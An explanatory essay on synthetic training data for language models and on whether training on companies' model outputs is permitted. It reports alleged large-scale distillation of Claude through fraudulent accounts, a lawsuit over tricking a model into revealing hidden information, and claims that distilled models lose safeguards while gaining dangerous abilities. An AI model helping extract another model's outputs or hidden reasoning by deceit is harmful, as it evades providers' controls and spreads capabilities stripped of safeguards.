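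In narrower tasks, a small amount of human data can make a disproportionate difference. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) studied fact verification and question answering from a given text. They held the amount of training data constant while replacing a growing share of the human examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5. Across eight datasets, replacing up to 90% usually reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. Restoring just 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably improved performance.

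They also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match the gain from human ones. They fitted the scores of models trained on synthetic data alone with the curve *y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁ log *x*, where *x* is the number of examples. If adding 200 human examples raised the score to *y*\*, a purely synthetic set would need exp((*y*\* − *a*₀)/*a*₁) examples to match it. For WANLI, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the estimate was more than 17,000 additional synthetic examples, or about 85 for each human one. Honovich's group had put the cost of human annotation at 25 or more times that of generation. At exactly 25 times, the 200 human examples would cost less than the synthetic examples needed to match them.

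The number of synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones varies widely by dataset. The median was 237 for the fact-checking dataset FEVER, while for questions about fairy tales the extrapolated curve gave an average above 280,000. Ashok and May warn against taking such extrapolations literally. People also wrote all the test sets, which could favor human training data, though the decline persisted when the researchers trained on some datasets and tested on others.

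### Filtering out errors

Only 54% of Self-Instruct's examples were fully valid, and an obvious remedy is to remove the bad ones. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. On all four test sets, GPT-4 rated the model trained on this subset higher than one trained on the full data. Three human judges compared the 13B versions on 160 prompts, and the model trained on the subset won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. A random subset of the same size did worse, so the benefit came from the selection.

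But the 13B model trained on filtered data fell from 47.9 to 46.1 on MMLU and gained less than one point on each of the three other benchmarks. Filtering improved its answers to open-ended requests more than its knowledge or problem solving. Chen and colleagues also applied the filter to Dolly, a collection of 15,000 human-written examples. Training on the 2,996 that passed again produced a better model than training on the full set, so human-written data can contain poor examples too.

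Selecting training examples does not always help. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many proposed selection methods did worse than random sampling when choosing large training sets from pools of millions of examples. The OpenThoughts researchers likewise found no significant benefit from filtering out wrong answers.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reversed the usual division of labor by taking passages that people had written on the web and having a model write the instruction each passage would answer. A LLaMA model first learned to do this from 3,200 human-written examples. It produced 502,133 pairs, and an instruction-tuned version then rated them and kept 41,821. Training on the selected pairs improved instruction following, with gains that continued as the set grew, while adding more unselected pairs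 brought no improvement. The 65B model won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, against 71.8% for a model trained on 9,000 human-annotated examples. GPT-4 was again the judge, and the selected web passages were about 50% longer than the human-written answers, so length may account for some of that lead.

### Sameness

A filter that checks examples one at a time cannot detect whether the whole collection is too uniform. The Self-Instruct team also worried that the trained model might be brittle on tasks that are rare in the pretraining text, including creative instructions.

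Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar finished models' answers are. They sampled 50 answers from each model to 100 open-ended requests, converted the answers to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and calculated the similarity of each pair, where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

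Their only reference point was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which they describe as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. They disputed the original paper's claim that the rest formed a second cluster, and found that changing the prompt made answers more varied.

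Neither group collected answers from people, so it is unknown how much more varied human answers would be. Jiang and colleagues name contamination from synthetic data, along with shared data sources, as a possible cause of the similarity between models. They did not test whether contamination was a cause, which would require training otherwise identical models on human and synthetic data. Ashok and May's results also give a reason not to rely on simple measures of variety. Their synthetic fact-checking claims contained fewer duplicates than the human ones (5.5% against 20.3% for FEVER) but made worse training data.

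### Model collapse

If each generation of models trains on text from the previous one, errors could accumulate and the text could become less varied. Researchers call this decline model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the usual experiments discard the original data at each step. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model generating new stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

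They also proved a version of this for linear regression. Suppose the first model has one unit of error. With replacement, each generation adds another unit, so the tenth has ten. With accumulation, the *i*-th generation adds only 1/*i*², because its data is a shrinking part of the total. Ten generations give 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55 units, and the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This bound depends on keeping the original data. If each generation trains on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset, the terms shrink only as 1/*i*, and the sum grows without limit.

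The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment therefore supports keeping the original data, whoever wrote it, but offers little evidence about human writing in particular. In a similar test with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It breaks a model's error into bias, variance, and a third term that comes from the difference between synthetic and real data. When the two are mixed, that third term generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. The two results are compatible because *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the total amount of data fixed and tests whether synthetic data makes a model worse than real data would, while the other analysis lets the data grow and tests whether the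 error increases forever.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They consider the catastrophic versions avoidable under normal practice, but take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss is the more relevant danger for instruction data. Self-Instruct fine-tuned GPT-3 once, after pretraining on human text, and people wrote six of the eight examples in each prompt for new tasks. It therefore did not train a model repeatedly on only its own output, but its data could still underrepresent unusual requests.

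### Dividing the work between people and GPT-4

Later stages of training often use a reward model, which learns from preference judgments. In each judgment, a person or a model picks the better of two answers. Wang, Lester Miranda and others developed HyPER, a system that decides whether a person or GPT-4 should judge each comparison.

"Hybrid Preferences" introduces MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four crowdworkers and by GPT-4 under the same guidelines. The paper trains a reward model on each of 200 versions of this dataset, which differ in which comparisons have human labels and which have GPT-4 labels, and measures each model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. It then fits a regression model to predict that accuracy from the kinds of comparisons that people labeled, such as those on a given subject or with very similar answers. To divide a new dataset between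 human and AI annotation, the paper's method, HyPER, simulates 500 possible divisions and picks the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

| Dataset | All human labels | All GPT-4 labels | HyPER's mixture | Human share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 60.4 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 37.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 79.7 | 69.6% |
| AlpacaFarm | 55.0 | 60.9 | 66.8 | 67.2% |
| ChatArena | 59.0 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 23.0% |

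GPT-4's labels alone beat human labels on three of the four datasets. Wang attributes the exception, HelpSteer2, to stricter quality control by its makers, who discarded comparisons on which annotators disagreed. Mixing the two kinds of labels beat using either alone on all four datasets. Human labels helped most when the two answers were moderately similar, or when the request was moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because easy cases don't need a person and the hardest are as difficult for people as for the model.

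HyPER learned to predict performance on RewardBench and was then tested mainly on RewardBench, which favors the mixture. In a second test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other areas. The mixture's advantage over the better single source shrank to between 0.2 and 1.1 points on three datasets, and on ChatArena the mixture did worse than either source. Training a language model directly on the preferences produced only small differences. The evidence for routing is therefore much stronger for reward models than for the language models that people eventually use.

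### The human work inside synthetic data

GPT-4's labels depend on human judgment even though they are called synthetic. Wang describes such labels as human preferences obtained indirectly, since GPT-4 was itself trained on human preferences. Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, was also trained on them. Magpie needs no seed tasks, but it needs a model that can already generate the kinds of requests users make.

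Self-Instruct depended less on such work than its successors did, though people also wrote most of GPT-3's pretraining text. In Ashok and May's experiments, even the "purely synthetic" training sets came from prompts that contained human-written examples.

A comparison of prices per example therefore leaves out the cost of the annotation used to train the teacher model and the cost of quality control. For MultiPref, Wang's team recruited 289 crowdworkers at $15 to $20 an hour after a qualification test that about two-thirds of applicants failed. Ashok and May worry that if demand for such work falls, the remaining annotators will face worse pay and conditions.

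### Automatic verification

For some tasks, a program can check an answer without judgment from a person or another model. In one such method, which the Tülu 3 project named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 on the same principle. Wang proposes extending verification to facts, reasoning and safety by combining document search, software tools and formal proof, and then using both the successes and the failures in training. Such a system could have looked up the Jefferson quotation that Self-Instruct accepted unchecked.

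Verification would also make self-generated tasks more useful. If a model invents a programming exercise and writes a solution, running the solution against reliable tests can expose an error that the model would otherwise learn from. However, if the same model writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the solution. Passing the tests also does not show that the exercise resembles anything a user would ask for, and requests such as a cover letter have no comparable test.

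## Whether training on a company's model outputs is permitted

Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons. Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use, and that limit also applies to models built from it. OpenAI, whose model generated the training data, did not let its customers develop competing models. The group also had not designed adequate safety measures for general use. The public demo had a content filter and watermarked its text, but the group later took it down because of hosting costs and the filter's weaknesses.

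Two of the three reasons were legal restrictions, set by different companies on different things. The third, the lack of safety measures, was a reason for caution rather than a legal bar. The data also had its own license, and copyright in the text is another issue.

### Four separate restrictions

| Restriction | What it covers | Whom it binds | Alpaca's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model license | the model's parameters and any model built from them | anyone who uses them | LLaMA: non-commercial use only |
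| Dataset license | whatever copyright the publisher holds in the data | anyone who needs the publisher's permission to copy it | CC BY-NC 4.0: non-commercial use, with credit |
| Contract with the company whose model wrote the data | the customer's use of the service and its outputs | the customer | OpenAI: no competing models |
| Copyright in the outputs | original expression by a human author | everyone, where it exists | probably little, under US law |

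In March 2023, the software company Databricks trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca's data, but started from GPT-J, a base model that anyone may use commercially. LLaMA's license didn't apply because Dolly wasn't built on LLaMA. The license on Alpaca's dataset and OpenAI's terms were still a problem for anyone who wanted to sell Dolly.

The dataset's Creative Commons license is weaker than it looks, because it only gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If nobody holds copyright in a text, nobody needs permission to copy it, and the non-commercial condition has no force. Copyright may well protect the 175 seed tasks, which people wrote, and it might protect the selection of examples, but it is less likely to protect the 52,000 tasks that a model generated.

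### The companies' terms

OpenAI still has the ban that worried the Stanford group. Its *Business Terms* prohibit customers from using outputs "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", though its Services Agreement allows a "Permitted Exception". For individual users, the *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and extracting outputs automatically.

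Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts access to its service rather than the use of outputs. Its *Commercial Terms* bar customers from accessing the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the full clause, which makes an exception for anything Anthropic expressly approves. The clause also forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to build such a product or service.

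OpenAI assigns its rights in outputs to the user, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*, and Anthropic assigns its rights "(if any)" to the customer. A customer's promise not to train a competing model on an output therefore applies even if the customer owns that output.

### Someone who only downloads the data

Suppose a researcher with an OpenAI account generates a dataset and posts it online. A startup that has never had an OpenAI account downloads it and uses it to train a chatbot that the startup plans to sell.

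A contract generally binds only the parties to it. The startup made no promise to OpenAI, so OpenAI would have trouble suing it for breach. OpenAI also could not easily claim that the startup took its property, since OpenAI gave the researcher its rights in the text. OpenAI might argue that the startup knowingly induced the researcher to break the contract, but that would be hard to show if the startup just found a public file. The startup would face more legal risk from the researcher, if the researcher holds copyright in the dataset and licensed it for non-commercial use.

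The researcher did accept the terms and faces more legal risk. Publishing a dataset is different from developing a competing model, but under Anthropic's wording a customer who helps someone else develop one is also in breach. A publisher who allows only research use, as the Stanford group did, has a better defense than one who advertises the data to chatbot companies.

The answer is less clear if the startup has an OpenAI account for another purpose, such as drafting emails. It has then accepted the ban, and the outcome would depend on whether "Output" includes text that another customer generated. Anthropic's ban would be harder to apply, because the startup did not access Claude to build its chatbot. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

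### Copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud

Copyright in the outputs is the only one of the four restrictions that could bind someone who had accepted no terms and used no licensed model. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) concludes that if outputs have no copyright, training another model on them does not infringe it, "at least under traditional doctrine". Copyright also does not protect ideas, systems or methods of operation, and Karim argues that distillation copies a model's behavior rather than its text.

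That last step does not follow for a dataset such as Alpaca's, which contains the teacher's answers word for word. The human-authorship rule is the stronger argument, though it has limits. Thaler had named a machine as the sole author, so the court did not decide how much human prompting or editing would be enough for copyright. A model can also reproduce a passage from its training text, in which case its writer might have a claim, though the AI company would not.

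Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, reviews the other possible claims under US law. Trade secret law requires a company to make reasonable efforts to keep information secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. An appeals court once allowed a trade secret claim over mass copying of online insurance quotes, but that case also involved a private database and allegations of copied software code. A recent lawsuit alleged trade secret violations for tricking a model into revealing hidden information, but it settled before the court ruled on the merits.

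Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the analysis would change if distillers could obtain a model's full, non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic alleged that several companies had done so. If Anthropic can prove this, its trade secret claim would be stronger than the one Sokhansanj assessed.

Sokhansanj considers the federal computer fraud statute the more promising route. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether a user had entered a part of a system that was closed to them, regardless of their purpose. Breaking the terms of service therefore usually doesn't violate the statute, but returning under a false identity after the company has cut off access might. On this view, fraud used to obtain outputs for distillation may be illegal even when the training is not, and a graduate student who trains a small model on a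 few thousand outputs from an honest account faces little risk under the statute.

### The companies' case

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading labs routinely apply to their own models. It objects that competitors break its terms and acquire abilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, that developing them would take. It also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. Anthropic supports US export controls on chips, and argues that if Chinese labs make up for scarce chips by distilling American models, their progress is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

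The February post accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month, as Just Security reported. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and most of the numbers were much larger.

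| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
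| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count given | – |

The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check them. They also include exchanges made for purposes other than collecting model answers to copy. Zhipu, for example, allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already taken. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, exposing private information, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

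SenseTime's case is the closest to that of the startup that only downloads a file. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from outside vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Unlike the startup, SenseTime allegedly also used Claude directly to build its training pipeline.

The clearest published reply came from Tian Feng, who was outside the accused companies' management. Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted him in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Tian called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a widely used technique. He is a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, and Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. His quoted reply defends distillation,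 which Anthropic also accepts as a technique, but does not address the alleged fraudulent accounts. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared.

The argument about safeguards has some support, though mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the data contained little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards did not carry over to them. This is compatible with the drop in toxicity that Gudibande's group saw, because a student model can learn to refuse only if its data contains refusals, and a company that wants coding skill has little reason to collect them.

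In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same claim as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These figures probably leave out any extraction that Anthropic did not detect.

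许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and gave up meaningful revenue. According to the article, the company guards Claude's reasoning closely because a student model trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces therefore reduced the data's usefulness without eliminating it.

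### The critics' answer

Critics point out that AI companies built their own models from other people's work. In July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who alleged that it had pirated their books to train Claude, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

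This is a better argument against giving the companies new rights than against enforcing their contracts, since it does not release a customer from a contract. Sokhansanj warns that if labs may learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models, a few companies will end up with even more of the technology and its profits.

Critics also doubt that distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' progress. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, responded to the February allegations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. Lambert's own team had used about 20 billion tokens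 for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. He still did not consider distillation a crucial factor, partly because a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which no teacher can supply.

This opinion is careful but not neutral, since Lambert's team also relies on synthetic data. The September figures weaken it. The new count for DeepSeek is about 80 times the old one, and at Lambert's rate Alibaba's exchanges would amount to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of distillation's effect, since DeepSeek's own distilled models made large gains in mathematics from only 800,000 examples, though those models were small. Public research does not support a confident answer about how much distillation helps a model that is already near the frontier.

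The US government has taken limited action on the companies' complaints. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would allow sanctions. But the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Sokhansanj supports measures against fraudulent access, but wants a federal testing center to study whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities before Congress takes further action.

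### How builders responded

Lambert writes in Interconnects that academics and open-model builders worried about the bans in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded later in 2024 and no company had taken action against any of the smaller ones. This is more reassuring for a research group than for a business, which could lose its access or face a lawsuit if it became a serious competitor.

Some developers avoided the problem by returning to human-written data. After its first Dolly model, Databricks had its employees write the Dolly dataset and released it for commercial use in April 2023. The same month, the Open Assistant project published conversations that thousands of volunteers had written and rated. Both datasets are free of any AI company's terms, provided the contributors did not paste in a chatbot's answers.

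Others chose teacher models whose licenses permit training on their outputs. Meta's license for Llama 2 prohibited using its outputs to improve other language models, but from Llama 3.1, in 2024, Meta allowed it if the new model's name begins with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly permits distillation, but OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek had no permission from OpenAI to pass on. People who train on R1's outputs would still be in much the same position as the startup, since they made no promise to OpenAI.

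Builders who combine many datasets have to trace where each one came from. For Tülu 3, a later version of the models described above, Wang tracked the datasets' origins and licenses by hand. The resulting instruction dataset performed well, and people could use it even commercially. Wang adds that this method is "not scalable to a large set of sources" and begins to fail when people transform datasets in many ways. WizardLM's data, which began as Alpaca's instructions, had already gone through several such transformations. If someone now replaced all its answers with ones from an openly licensed model, OpenAI's models would still have written most of the questions.
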